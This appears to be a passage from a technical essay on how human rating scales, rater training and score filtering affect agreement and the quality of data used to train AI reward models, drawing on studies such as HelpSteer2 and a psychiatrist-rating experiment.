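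Survey researchers disagree about the best number of points even for attitudes. Maitland (2009), in *How Many Scale Points Should I Include for Attitudinal Questions?*, summarises three bodies of evidence. A 1997 review by Krosnick and Fabrigar favoured five to seven points. Alwin compared repeated answers to more than 300 survey questions and found two-point scales the most reliable, followed by four, five and nine points, with six and seven lower. Saris and Gallhofer argued for up to 11. Two-point answers are easier to repeat because people report only which side they are on, not how strongly they feel, but these answers don't necessarily give a researcher as much information.

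Simulations of long questionnaires apply even less directly. *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity* simulated answers to 30 related questions and found that the best number of points was between four and seven. Adding up 30 answers smooths out much of the rounding in each one, but a developer who collects a single helpfulness score from each rater can't do this.

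### Why more points might make scores worse

In theory, adding points to a scale never hurts if error stays the same. But retest reliability in Preston and Colman's study fell from 0.94 with nine points to 0.90 with 101, a significant difference. Sun and colleagues suggest that error grows with the number of options, because people cannot reliably tell a 71 from a 72 and may get tired or overwhelmed.

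In simulations of scales with 2 to 20 points, the rater's error increased linearly with each added point. The best scale had seven points when the error rose from 0.05 to 0.5 standard deviations of true quality, five when it rose from 0.1 to 1, and four when it rose from 0.2 to 2.

These optima depend on a growth rate that Sun and colleagues assumed and nobody has measured. The simulated raters were also very accurate at the optimal scale lengths. In the fast condition, where four points worked best, their error on the four-point scale was only 0.4 standard deviations, equivalent to a reliability of about 0.86 before rounding. Untrained raters of model responses are usually far less reliable than that even on short scales, and nobody knows how much worse a longer scale would make them.

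However, some evidence from real respondents favors a slider over a seven-point scale. Sun and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Haslbeck and colleagues, who randomly assigned people to report their moods on one or the other six times a day for two weeks. The slider reports correlated more strongly with separate measures of mental health problems. These people were again reporting on themselves.

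### Several raters scoring the same thing

Studies in which several people score the same thing come closer to what a developer needs. According to Preston and Colman, the psychologist P. M. Symonds was the first to argue, in 1924, that agreement between raters is best with seven points. In the 1950s A. W. Bendig found that agreement was roughly constant from three points to nine and lower at 11. In 1985 Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer simulated pairs of raters and found that reliability rose from two points to seven, then barely changed from seven to 100. Because the raters were simulated, the study could not have shown any loss of reliability from tiredness or confusion.

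A large recent dataset shows what happens when researchers merge points after the fact. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, analysed scores from a forecasting tournament. Participants predicted political and economic events and explained their reasoning, and other participants scored the explanations for usefulness from 1 to 5. The researchers took the 850 pairs of raters who had scored at least 100 of the same explanations, then merged the five points into three (1–2, 3 and 4–5) and into two (1–3 and 4–5):

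| Points | Average correlation between raters | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Pairs of raters agreed 68.6% of the time on the two-point version, but the correlation shows that the scores had become less informative. A developer who shortened the scale to get better agreement would be using the wrong measure.

Rounding probably doesn't explain the whole drop. If the raters' underlying opinions followed a normal distribution and the cut fell in the middle, merging the scale to two points would lower a correlation of 0.33 to a little over 0.2. A cut that fell off-centre for many raters could explain the rest. A severe rater might seldom go above 3 and a lenient one seldom below 4. This difference in severity has little effect on correlation on the full scale, but a fixed cut turns it into disagreement.

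The raters never used a two-point or three-point scale. Their ratings were merged into fewer points afterward, and people who know they have only two options may choose differently from people whose 3 is later counted as low. The raters were also experienced forecasters with a checklist of good practices. Merging would presumably damage less experienced raters' scores too, but the loss could be larger or smaller.

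*On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013) suggests that where scores are cut can matter more than how many points the scale has. The study merged six-point relevance scores for search results into three and two points. The six-point scores generally worked best. A two-point version cut in the middle did only slightly worse, while one with a very strict or very lax cut did far worse. A three-point version beat the six-point scores in one condition, where different users had supplied the scores and the preferences used to test them. Here too, the researcher merged one set of scores instead of giving different raters different scales.

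Even when raters agree on a scale with more points, they may not be agreeing about quality. In the tournament data, an explanation's average score had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of its word count and only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast it supported. Length had almost no relation to accuracy. Higher scores went with more accurate forecasts only among the lowest-scored third of the explanations, so differences in the upper part of the scale were of little use for judging accuracy.

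Accuracy is a harsh standard because a well-reasoned forecast can turn out wrong. Karvetski and colleagues still found a stronger link between ratings and accuracy in a second dataset, in which people rated 42,809 explanations for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The average ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.19 and separated better forecasts from worse ones across the whole range. They also correlated with the square root of explanation length at 0.53. A scale with more points would record this preference for length more precisely, along with everything else that influences the ratings.

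### When raters use only the ends

Merging the points of a scale loses little information if raters rarely use the middle. For *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a reward model for questions that peer reviewers ask about research papers. In a pilot, annotators scored each question from 1 to 5 on effort, evidence and grounding in the paper. A quarter of the way through, more than 85% of the scores were 1 or 5. The main study used a yes or no for each quality.

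The annotators were the researchers themselves, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. The qualities may be close to all-or-nothing. A question about a paper either points to a specific result in it or doesn't, so a 3 for evidence has no obvious meaning. Helpfulness can be partial, since a response can do half of what a user asked.

The yes-or-no labels, from a study with 572 annotated question-paper pairs, were good enough to train a reward model that predicted held-out labels correctly 72% of the time on average, compared with 53% for GPT-5 without tuning. Sharma and colleagues did not train a second model on five-point scores, so the result doesn't show whether changing the scale made a difference.

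### Whether raters can tell the points apart

Counting how often raters use each score will reveal unused scores in the middle of the scale. A Rasch model can also show whether each point covers a distinct range of quality. If every point does, the model's thresholds between neighbouring scores rise steadily from the bottom of the scale to the top.

Take a three-point scale of 0, 1 and 2, a rater of average severity and a response of exactly average quality:

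| Thresholds | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5, then 0.5 (ordered) | 27% | 45% | 27% |
| 0.5, then −0.5 (disordered) | 38% | 23% | 38% |

An average response most often gets the middle score when the thresholds are ordered. When they are disordered, it is more likely to get either extreme than the middle score, which is never the most likely score at any level of quality. The usual remedy is to merge the middle score with one of its neighbours and refit the model.

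Nine of the ten questions in the Measuring Hate Speech project gave crowdworkers five options, typically from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Many of these options had to be merged to produce a well-calibrated scale. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) describes the merged version, which keeps all five options only for the questions on sentiment and respect. Two other questions have four options, one has three, and those on status, dehumanisation, violence and genocide have two. The same workers could apparently use five points to rate how respectful a comment is, but not to rate whether it calls for violence. The number of usable points seems to depend on the question as well as on the people answering it.

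Raters can agree closely on a question even when its thresholds are out of order. Sachdeva and Boudol gave the ten questions to nine language models and fitted a Rasch model to the answers. On the violence question, the models had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, although their thresholds were badly out of order. The crowdworkers' alpha for that question was 0.697 on a reference set of 70 comments, and their response options also had to be merged down to two.

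The two findings are compatible. If nearly every comment obviously does or doesn't call for violence, raters will mostly agree on which end of the scale to choose, so alpha will be high and the middle options will rarely be used. The reference comments covered the whole range of severity, so they probably included many obvious cases.

Disordered thresholds matter most when a reward model is trained by regression, which treats a 2 as exactly halfway between a 0 and a 4. If raters give a 2 mainly when they are confused, the target is misleading, and merging or discarding those scores may help. But the forecasting results are a reason not to merge by default. A developer who finds disordered thresholds could merge only the points involved and then check that the correlation between raters has not fallen.

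### Labels and behavioural anchors

A label such as "good" leaves raters to decide what counts as good. A behavioural anchor describes something they can check for, such as "answers the question but contains a factual error". HelpSteer2's scale combines plain labels like "mostly helpful" with descriptions closer to anchors, like "misses the overall goal in some way".

Anchors ought to reduce differences in severity between raters, since they leave less to each rater's own standard. Maitland reports that Saris and Gallhofer make a similar argument about attitude questions. Some people use extreme words and others use moderate ones, so two people with the same opinion may choose different points. Fixed reference points at both ends, such as "completely disagree" and "completely agree", should reduce this variation, which matters more on long scales.

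Labels alone do not produce high agreement. Two raters in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) scored 300 machine-written continuations on a five-point scale that named and described every point. Their scores were within one point of each other 82.7% of the time, but linearly weighted kappa was only 0.324. The labels were "very poor", "fair", "good", "very good" and "excellent". Three of the five are positive, and nothing lies between "very poor" and "fair", so the labels may have led the raters to cluster their scores at the top.

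The forecasters in Karvetski and colleagues' study had labels close to behavioural anchors. A 1 meant "not at all useful" with no use of the checklist, and a 5 meant "extremely useful" with great integration of it, but their kappa was only 0.24. Neither study had a comparison group with unlabelled points, so agreement might have been even lower without the labels. Karpinska and colleagues' crowdworkers, who had labels only at the two ends, agreed even less, but they differed in so many other ways that the comparison means little.

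Even the numbers printed next to the points can change the scores. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) cites an experiment by Tourangeau and colleagues, published in 2007, in which numbering seven points from −3 to +3 instead of 1 to 7 moved people's answers towards the positive end, apparently because a minus sign makes a low score feel harsher. If a developer made this change halfway through a project, raters would seem to have suddenly become more lenient.

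### Midpoints

Survey researchers worry about middle points because some people choose the middle to describe their view, while others choose it because they have no view or don't want to work one out. Maitland reports that in Alwin's data, three-point scales were less reliable than two-point or four-point ones, which suggests that the midpoint reduced reliability. There was no clear evidence that five-point scales were less reliable than four-point or six-point ones. With five points, people who lean slightly one way can say so without using the middle.

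The concern applies less to helpfulness. An attitude scale usually has two opposite sides with a neutral point between them, but a helpfulness scale runs from none to a lot, with a moderate amount in the middle. In HelpSteer2, a 2 means "partially helpful", so it is a poor substitute for "don't know". A separate option to skip the item would be better for that. Alwin also found that one-sided attitude scales were most reliable with four or five points.

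### Sliders

A slider avoids nearly all rounding and ties, but it is less clear whether it produces better scores. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* concludes from earlier comparisons that neither continuous nor ordinal scales are consistently more reliable or more valid. For machine-written text, *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) describes a comparison by Belz and Kow in which continuous and discrete scales led to similar results, although raters preferred the continuous ones.

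The evidence most favourable to finer scales comes from *Baby Bear* (2024), which collected ten sentiment annotations for each review with several kinds of scale. Sliders and ordinary point scales were the most consistent when the researchers compared randomly drawn annotations. The slider's scores were closest to the known correct labels, and its advantage was noticeable when only one annotator had scored each review. Rounding should matter most then, because there are no other scores to average it out. Sentiment is easier to judge than helpfulness, though, so these annotators may have made finer distinctions than raters of model responses can.

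Much of a slider's precision is wasted when raters are inconsistent. Rounding a 100-point slider to five equal steps adds an error with a standard deviation of about 5.8 points, while 29% of the time, crowdworkers in PluriHarms gave prompts with the same meaning scores more than 15 points apart. Still, a developer who already has slider scores gains little by rounding them, because the extra digits don't harm training and they prevent ties. The stronger reasons to choose a scale with few points are that each point can have its own description and that people find it quicker to use. Preston and Colman's respondents rated the five-point scale 85 out of 100 for speed and the 101-point scale 71.

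## What training, guidelines and screening do to agreement

Developers can raise agreement by writing clearer guidelines, having raters practise against agreed scores, or removing raters or scores. Guidelines and practice can change how people judge, but removing raters or scores changes only which judgements stay in the dataset, so agreement can rise even if nobody judges better. Published agreement figures often mix the effects of several of these methods, as HelpSteer2's do.

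### How agreement rose in HelpSteer2

At least three of HelpSteer2's 1,000 or so raters scored each response. They also ticked boxes for faults, such as incorrect information or a contradiction, and stated how confident they were. If the helpfulness scores for a response differed by more than two points, two more raters scored it. Wang and colleagues report an average of 3.41 raters per response, which implies that about a fifth of the responses needed two extra raters.

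Agreement was low at first, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness. NVIDIA and its vendor then clarified how the guidelines applied to edge cases, such as whether a coherence score should account for earlier turns of the conversation. They kept only the three scores in closest agreement for each response. Every annotation went through at least two human reviews as well as automated checks, and the vendor removed the work of raters it did not trust or who consistently disagreed with others. After these steps, kappa for helpfulness was 0.706.

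Finally, the researchers dropped every prompt for which annotators' helpfulness scores for either response still differed by more than two points. This removed about 10% of the samples and raised kappa to 0.791. Over the whole project, NVIDIA and the vendor discarded about half of all annotations.

| Attribute | Initial kappa | Rise from the improvements | Rise from the last step | Final kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
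| Helpfulness | 0.465 | +0.241 | +0.085 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | +0.243 | +0.078 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | +0.218 | +0.041 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | +0.123 | +0.011 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | +0.194 | +0.012 | 0.548 |

Nobody rescored anything in the last step, so the rise in kappa from 0.706 to 0.791 did not come from better judgement. The other attributes fit this explanation. The rule used only the helpfulness scores, and kappa rose by about 0.08 for helpfulness and for correctness, which is nearly the same thing in this dataset, but by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity.

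The earlier rise from 0.465 to 0.706 is harder to explain. Clearer guidelines probably helped, since kappa more than doubled for coherence, one of the attributes the new guidance covered. But the vendor was removing raters and scores over the same period, and Wang and colleagues give only one figure for the combined effect.

### Random scores with a kappa of 0.82

Keeping only the closest three of five scores can make raters appear to agree when they don't. Suppose every response deserves a 2, and five raters ignore the responses and pick scores from 0 to 4 at random. One response gets 0, 1, 1, 3 and 4, and the closest three scores are 0, 1 and 1. Another gets 0, 2, 3, 4 and 4, and the closest three are 3, 4 and 4. The dataset then contains three raters who agree that the first response is poor and three who agree that the second is good.

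There are 3,125 ways in which five raters can score a response on this scale. Working through all of them, and breaking ties at random, gives these results:

| Rule | Quadratic weighted kappa | Typical error of the average score |
|---|---|---|
| Three raters, keep every score | 0 | 0.82 |
| Three raters, drop responses whose scores differ by more than two points | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| Three raters, add two if the scores differ by more than two points, keep the closest three | 0.67 | 1.18 |
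| Five raters, keep the closest three | 0.82 | 1.24 |

The last column is the root-mean-square distance between the average of the kept scores and the true value of 2. This error increases as kappa rises. Averaging all five scores would give an error of 0.63, about half the error from averaging the closest three. When scores are random, the closest three can cluster anywhere on the scale, and dropping the other two removes the scores that would have pulled the average back towards 2.

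Real raters do much better than random scoring, which would trigger the extra pair of raters for 48% of responses, compared with about a fifth in HelpSteer2. Dropping outliers can also make an average more accurate. If four attentive raters give a response a 3 and a fifth clicks 0 without reading it, removing the 0 raises the average from 2.4 to 3, which is presumably closer to the truth. So selection helps when most raters are careful and a few are careless, but does harm when errors are large and common. Crowdworkers like those on Mechanical Turk, whose alphas were near zero, may be closer to the second case.

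NVIDIA's procedure also differed from the rules in the table. On a scale of 0 to 4, the closest three of five scores never differ by more than two points, so the last step would have had nothing to remove if the vendor had chosen the three by helpfulness alone and had always found the extra raters. The vendor may have compared raters on all five attributes. The published figures are therefore not enough to calculate how much of the 0.706 came from selection.

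A developer could test the effects of clearer guidelines and filtering separately by having new raters score a random sample of the original responses, including those the filters removed. Agreement among the new raters, with no scores discarded, would show how much the clearer guidelines had helped. Comparing their average scores with the stored ones would show whether filtering had made the stored scores more accurate.

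### Practice against agreed scores

The best-studied way to change how people judge is frame-of-reference training, which psychologists developed for managers who rate employees. A trainer explains each attribute and describes good and bad performance on it. The trainees then score some examples, and the trainer explains the agreed scores. For HelpSteer2, a trainer might show trainees the reply "No" to the yes-or-no question about religious comments, let them score it, and explain why it gets a 4 while the full-sentence reply gets a 3.

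*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) compared four kinds of rater training. One of these, rater error training, warns people about habits like leniency and halo. Studies by Borman in the 1970s and Pulakos in 1984 found that such warnings had almost no effect on accuracy. That makes sense, because a rater who has learned to avoid high scores will lower them even when the responses are good, so the scores look less lenient but are no more accurate.

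*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated this meta-analysis with more than four times as many studies and concludes that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy. Borman's differential accuracy was among the kinds of accuracy that improved most. It is based on the correlation between a rater's scores and the target scores across the people rated. This is encouraging for reward models, since a developer who turns scores into pairs needs raters to rank responses correctly and cares less about how strictly they score.

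"Accuracy" in these studies means closeness to target scores set by experts. Raters who learn the experts' standard usually move closer to those targets, and so agree more with each other. Whether they judge quality better depends on the targets. If the experts prefer long answers, training will spread that preference to raters who did not have it. In the earlier model of a score, training can replace some of the raters' individual opinions ($p_{ij}$) with a shared bias ($b_i$), which raises agreement but not validity.

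In *Rater training*, McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) tested the parts of rater training separately. They used a stricter control group than earlier studies, which they criticised for weak control groups that made it easy for training to look effective. Repeated practice made ratings more accurate, and feedback on the practice ratings strengthened the effect. The training content about accurate rating improved agreement between raters but not accuracy, so an increase in agreement is not enough to show that training has worked. A developer with a limited budget should probably spend it on practice with feedback rather than on a longer presentation of the guidelines.

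### Trials with doctors

Results from medicine are less encouraging. In *Effect of Rater Training on Reliability and Accuracy of Mini-CEX Scores*, Cook, Dupras and colleagues (2008) studied doctors who use a short form to score trainees seeing patients. They randomly assigned the doctors to attend a rater-training workshop immediately or later, and also compared all the doctors' scores before and after it. The doctors' average confidence rose from 3.8 to 4.4 on a scale of 1 to 6, but Cook and colleagues conclude that the workshop improved neither the reliability nor the accuracy of the scores.

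For live encounters with patients, the ICC rose from 0.18 before the workshop to 0.34 after it, but this may not mean that the doctors became better at rating. The standard error of measurement, the typical size of the error in a score, stayed about the same. If it did not change at all, the variance between trainees must have more than doubled to raise the ICC this much. The trainees whom the doctors saw after the workshop may have differed more in ability, or the doctors may have become better at telling trainees apart. This comparison has no control group, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

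Two other experiments also found little effect:

- Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, of technical skill assessments, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they scored trainees on suturing and knot-tying. The training had no significant effect on the assessment tools.
- Weitz and colleagues (2014) had 21 physicians score videos of 242 medical students performing a physical examination. According to *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, a review, some of the physicians had attended a 90-minute workshop four days earlier, where they scored four videos and discussed them. The workshop had no measurable effect on accuracy, but it made them stricter.

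Small experiments like these can miss a modest benefit. The physicians and surgeons also knew the subject well before training, so they may have had less to learn than crowdworkers who have never scored a model's response. Vergis, Leung and Roberston (2020), in *Rater Training in Medical Education*, searched seven databases and found only 14 prospective studies of training for physicians who evaluate trainees.

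If a project trains its raters partway through, and the training makes them harsher without making them more accurate, responses rated after the training will get lower scores than equally good ones rated before it.

### Three psychiatrists

If low agreement came mainly from ignorance, experts who had practised together should agree well. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having three certified psychiatrists score 360 responses by four language models to invented messages about mental health. They rated each response on eight factors, such as empathy, correctness and potential harm, using five-point scales with detailed descriptions. Beforehand, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the scales, scoring practice examples and discussing their differences.

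The three psychiatrists still agreed poorly. The single-rater ICC was 0.269 over all the scores, and for individual factors it ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (whether the response makes the model's limits clear) to 0.295 for active listening. The overall ICC slightly overstates their agreement. The average over the eight factors is only 0.21, and the overall ICC is probably higher because it counts differences between factors as real differences. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores would raise the overall ICC to 0.525.

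By the standard of the second premise, one psychiatrist's scores were mostly error. Jafari and colleagues reject that description. They interviewed the psychiatrists afterwards and concluded that each had applied a coherent clinical philosophy:

| Rater | Average score | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.19 | Whether the response could hurt someone |
| B | 3.76 | Whether the person would go on to seek help |
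| C | 3.64 | Whether the response fits the person's culture and circumstances |

The scores for boundaries are the clearest evidence for this view. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, including 96% of those that rater A gave a 4. In the interview, rater C explained that a high score required the model to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and few responses did. Rater A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

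Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low. A steady difference in level between raters is the more likely explanation, because the ICC for boundaries was slightly positive. Alpha also falls below zero when raters differ in this way and the responses vary little. If one rater gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though they didn't rank any responses in opposite orders.

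Jafari and colleagues' claim that rater C was consistently strict is less well supported. Rater C gave the highest average scores for severity and likelihood of harm, 4.73 and 4.78, which they take to mean that rater C saw the most harm. But they also describe every scale as running from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). If that applies to harm, rater C considered the responses safer than the other raters did. This seems more plausible, because rater A must also have averaged about 4 or more on these factors, and rater A generally passed responses that avoided harm.

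Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would help. They think longer discussion might only make the experts conform to each other, and that settling their disagreements would force someone to give up a defensible philosophy. Rater B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." Jafari and colleagues also point out that the experts saw one message each time and had to imagine the person who wrote it, so two raters who imagined different people could reasonably give different scores.

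This argument is strong for judgements about what would help a patient, but weaker for boundaries, where clearer guidelines can make scores reliable without changing raters' minds. A developer could replace the boundaries score with two yes-or-no questions: whether the response says it comes from an AI, and whether it refers the user to a professional. Raters A and C would probably give the same answers to both. They would still disagree about how much a reminder matters, but the developer could decide that openly when combining the answers into a reward.

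The study also can't show how much of the disagreement was principled. Each psychiatrist scored each response only once, so nobody knows how often they would have scored the same response differently a second time. With only three raters, one person's unusual standard has a large effect on every coefficient. Rater C's scores for boundaries were clearly not random, but raters interviewed after scoring can attribute ordinary inconsistency to a principle.

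### Thirty minutes of training in Korea

In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) gave their raters more help than most projects do. They wrote 90 prompts about Korean culture and society and collected answers from 31 language models. Fifteen native Korean speakers with university degrees, five of whom also wrote the paper, scored the answers from 1 to 5. Each rater had a scoring rubric and a reference answer that deserved a 5. Raters also attended a 30-minute training session with examples and had to justify every score.

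Two raters scored each answer. They gave the same score 52.2% of the time and scores one point apart 30.7% of the time. Son and colleagues excluded the remaining 17.1% of answers, where the scores were two or more points apart. Two people scoring at random would match only 20% of the time and differ by two or more points 48% of the time. The raters agreed most about the worst answers and least about the best ones, so developers who use scores to choose between several good answers would get less agreement than the overall figures suggest.

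The exclusion would have raised any agreement coefficient. If raters used all five scores equally often, the figures from before the exclusion imply a quadratic weighted kappa of at most 0.75, because each of the larger gaps between scores has a squared difference of at least four. Without those gaps, and with the same spread of scores, kappa would be about 0.91. Someone who saw only the finished dataset could easily credit the training with agreement that came from the exclusion.

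Son's study and the psychiatrists' show that a short training session and a detailed rubric leave a lot of disagreement, even among people who know the subject. Neither study had an untrained comparison group, so the training may have helped in both.

### What filters throw away

Some of the scores that a filter removes are among the most accurate in the dataset. Suppose a response gives the wrong date for a battle. Four raters don't notice and give it a 4 for correctness, while a fifth looks up the date and gives it a 1. A filter that keeps only the three closest scores will keep three 4s and remove the only score that reflects the error. If this happens often, the vendor will also notice that the fifth rater keeps disagreeing with the others, and may remove that rater from the project.

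Filters can remove a minority's preferences in the same way. If three raters want a blunt answer and give it a 4, and two find it useless and give it a 0, the average is 2.4. If a filter drops the two zeros, the average becomes 4, and the reward model is trained as if all the raters had agreed. Wang and colleagues set their limit at two points partly because raters can disagree for subjective reasons without having misunderstood the task.

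Dropping the responses that raters disagree about has another drawback, because raters disagree more on some topics than others. The psychiatrists' scores lay 0.60 points from their average for responses about suicidal thoughts and 0.46 points for responses about ADHD. The gap is small, but a strict filter would still tend to remove more of the responses about suicide, where a bad answer can do the most damage. Jafari and colleagues recommend treating high disagreement as a sign that a topic needs human review or more cautious behaviour from the model. They also suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start rating, so that developers can store it with each score.

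Developers can still discard some scores. Son and colleagues traced many of the largest disagreements in their data to raters who very quickly gave several answers in a row the same score, or who spent more than 1,000 seconds on one answer and had perhaps lost concentration. Removing scores for these reasons is safer than removing them for being unusual, because it keeps the scores of careful raters with minority opinions. Developers can also mix in a few responses with an obvious fault, such as an answer to a different question, and remove raters who repeatedly give them high scores.

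Screening raters before they start avoids paying for work that is later discarded, but simple qualifications are a weak screen. Karpinska and colleagues' stricter requirements for Mechanical Turk workers, for example, were associated with higher agreement on some days but not others. A short scoring test is closer to the job itself. Candidates for the original HelpSteer, for instance, had to score 35 sample responses. But such a test also selects people who already share the developer's standard, so it should use responses with clear faults and leave out those on which careful people differ.

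## How much rater error a reward model can learn through

The third premise, that scores that are mostly error cannot train a reward model, is false as a general claim. Random errors largely cancel if there are enough scores, because training averages over thousands of responses. Errors that follow a pattern do not cancel, and in at least one real dataset the scores had no measurable relation to quality.

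### Averaging several raters

Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in psychology, splits a score into true quality and an error unrelated to it. In these terms, single-rater reliability is

$$s = t + e, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

If the raters' errors are independent, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of $k$ raters:

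$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

If one rater's scores have a reliability of 0.3, the average of two raters' scores has a reliability of 0.46, the average of five has 0.68, and the average of ten has 0.81. If one rater's scores have a reliability of only 0.1, it takes 36 raters to reach 0.8. Averages can therefore be reliable even when single scores are not. For example, the crowdworkers barely agreed on any one story, but their averages over about 600 scores separated human writing from GPT-2's.

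Misapplying the formula can overstate the reliability of averaged ratings. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had 151 crowdworkers rate language models' responses for traits such as caution and verbosity. Agreement on individual responses was modest, with ICCs between 0.18 and 0.43. Each model's overall score was an average of many ratings (median 37). With 37 ratings, the formula would predict reliabilities of about 0.89 to 0.97, but Contreras measured reliabilities of only 0.31 to 0.62.

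The gap arises because the 37 ratings covered about a dozen different responses and were meant to compare models rather than individual responses. A cautious model still gives some bold answers, and that variation counts as error when comparing how cautious the models are. Working backwards through the formula shows that differences between the models made up only about 1% to 4% of the variance in a single rating. Averaging the ratings still produced a usable measurement, though a much weaker one than the agreement on single responses would suggest.

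### How often a noisy rater orders two responses correctly

A reliability of 0.3 sounds worse than it is for a developer who mainly needs to know which of two responses is better. Suppose a rater scores two randomly chosen responses, and that true quality and errors both follow normal distributions. The true difference is $D = t_1 - t_2$ and the difference in scores is $S = D + (e_1 - e_2)$. Their correlation is

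$$\frac{2\sigma_t^2}{\sqrt{2\sigma_t^2 \cdot 2(\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2)}} = \sqrt{\rho}$$

The rater orders the pair correctly when $D$ and $S$ have the same sign. For two normal variables with mean zero and correlation $r$, the chance of that is $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(r)/\pi$. (One can picture the two variables as the shadows that an arrow pointing in a random direction casts on two lines. The angle between the lines is $\arccos r$, and the shadows have opposite signs for a share $\arccos(r)/\pi$ of directions.) So

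$$P(\text{correct order}) = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{\rho}}{\pi}, \qquad P(\text{two raters agree}) = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

The second formula has $\rho$ instead of $\sqrt\rho$ because both raters' differences contain error, which lowers the correlation between them.

| Single-rater reliability | Correct order | Two raters give the same order | Raters needed for a reliability of 0.8 |
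|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 53% | 36 |
| 0.2 | 65% | 56% | 16 |
| 0.3 | 68% | 60% | 10 |
| 0.465 | 74% | 65% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 67% | 4 |
| 0.8 | 85% | 80% | 1 |

The value 0.465 is the kappa for helpfulness in HelpSteer2 before NVIDIA and its vendor raised it. If that kappa is a fair guide to reliability, more than half the variation in those scores was error, which fits the second premise's description. A rater with that reliability would still order about three in four random pairs of responses correctly.

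The two raters agree with each other only 65% of the time, but each can still be doing much better than guessing, because much of the disagreement comes from one being wrong while the other is right. If every pair were equally hard, two raters who were each right 74% of the time would agree on 61% of pairs. The raters here agree somewhat more often because both tend to be right about pairs with a large difference in quality.

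This simplified model ignores ties, which are common on a five-point scale, and draws the two responses from the whole collection. A developer usually compares two responses to the same prompt, which differ less in quality. If half the variance in quality lies between prompts, a reliability of 0.465 overall falls to 0.30 within prompts, and the rater orders 69% of pairs correctly. Having one rater score both responses raises that percentage, because the rater's severity affects both scores equally.

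### Why random errors fade during training

If the errors have an average of zero and are unrelated to anything about the responses, the expected loss of a regression model with output $r$ splits into two parts:

$$E\bigl[(r-s)^2\bigr] = E\bigl[(r-t)^2\bigr] + \sigma_e^2$$

The second part of the expected loss is the same for every reward model, so the model with the lowest expected loss is the one that outputs true quality. This holds whether reliability is 0.8 or 0.1. Random error doesn't change which model is best; it only makes that model harder to find from limited data.

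For example, suppose a false claim lowers a response's quality by one point, and the scores of otherwise comparable responses have a standard deviation of 1.27, as in HelpSteer2. With 20 responses that contain a false claim and 20 that don't, the difference between the two average scores has a standard error of 0.40, so the estimated penalty could easily be off by half a point. With 2,000 of each, the standard error falls to 0.04, even though the individual scores are no more accurate and no response is scored twice.

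Lower reliability therefore increases the number of scores a developer needs. If the true spread in quality stays the same and reliability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the total variance of the scores quadruples, and the developer needs about four times as many scores to estimate such a penalty equally well. Many projects could collect that many scores.

The argument is weaker for a large neural network than for a simple average. The network has to learn which features of a response matter, and with enough passes over the data it can memorise individual scores, errors included. Wang and colleagues limited this memorisation when they trained on HelpSteer2 by making only two passes and keeping the version with the lowest loss on held-out scores. Pairwise training also tolerates random mistakes, which shrink the gap between two responses' rewards but don't reverse their order as long as raters choose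 the better response more than half the time.

### Errors with a pattern

Suppose raters give an extra half point to any response with headings and bullet points, whatever its content. The average score of formatted responses will be half a point too high, even after a million scores. The reward model with the lowest expected loss outputs quality plus this bonus, so more data helps the model learn the error more precisely.

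Reidsma and Carletta showed the contrast in a simulation. They generated 3,000 items, each with a correct label from a set of five and one feature with five possible values. They corrupted the labels to imitate human coders, making 200 versions with kappas from 0 to 1. For each version, they trained a small neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted labels and the correct ones.

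When the simulated coders made random mistakes, the network scored higher against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones, because it often predicted the right label where the coder had made a mistake. Against the corrupted labels, those predictions counted as errors. The network could learn despite random errors even at very low kappas.

In the other condition, the coder overused the rarest of the five labels. The network learned to overuse it too, and because the test labels had the same bias, its measured accuracy was spuriously high. When the feature predicted the correct label very strongly, this happened only at kappas below about 0.55, but when the relationship was weak, it could happen at kappas above 0.8, which most researchers would consider safe.

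Learning is easy in the simulation because the 2,000 training items include about 400 examples of each of the five values, which gives random errors many chances to cancel. A reward model has to score responses that differ in many ways, and some features that matter will appear only a few times in the data, so random errors in those few scores may not cancel.

The way a developer assigns work determines whether one rater's habit acts as random noise or as a pattern the reward model learns. If a harsh rater scores a random tenth of the responses, the harshness is unrelated to their content and averages out like other random error. If the same rater scores all the answers to medical questions, the reward model learns to score medical answers lower.

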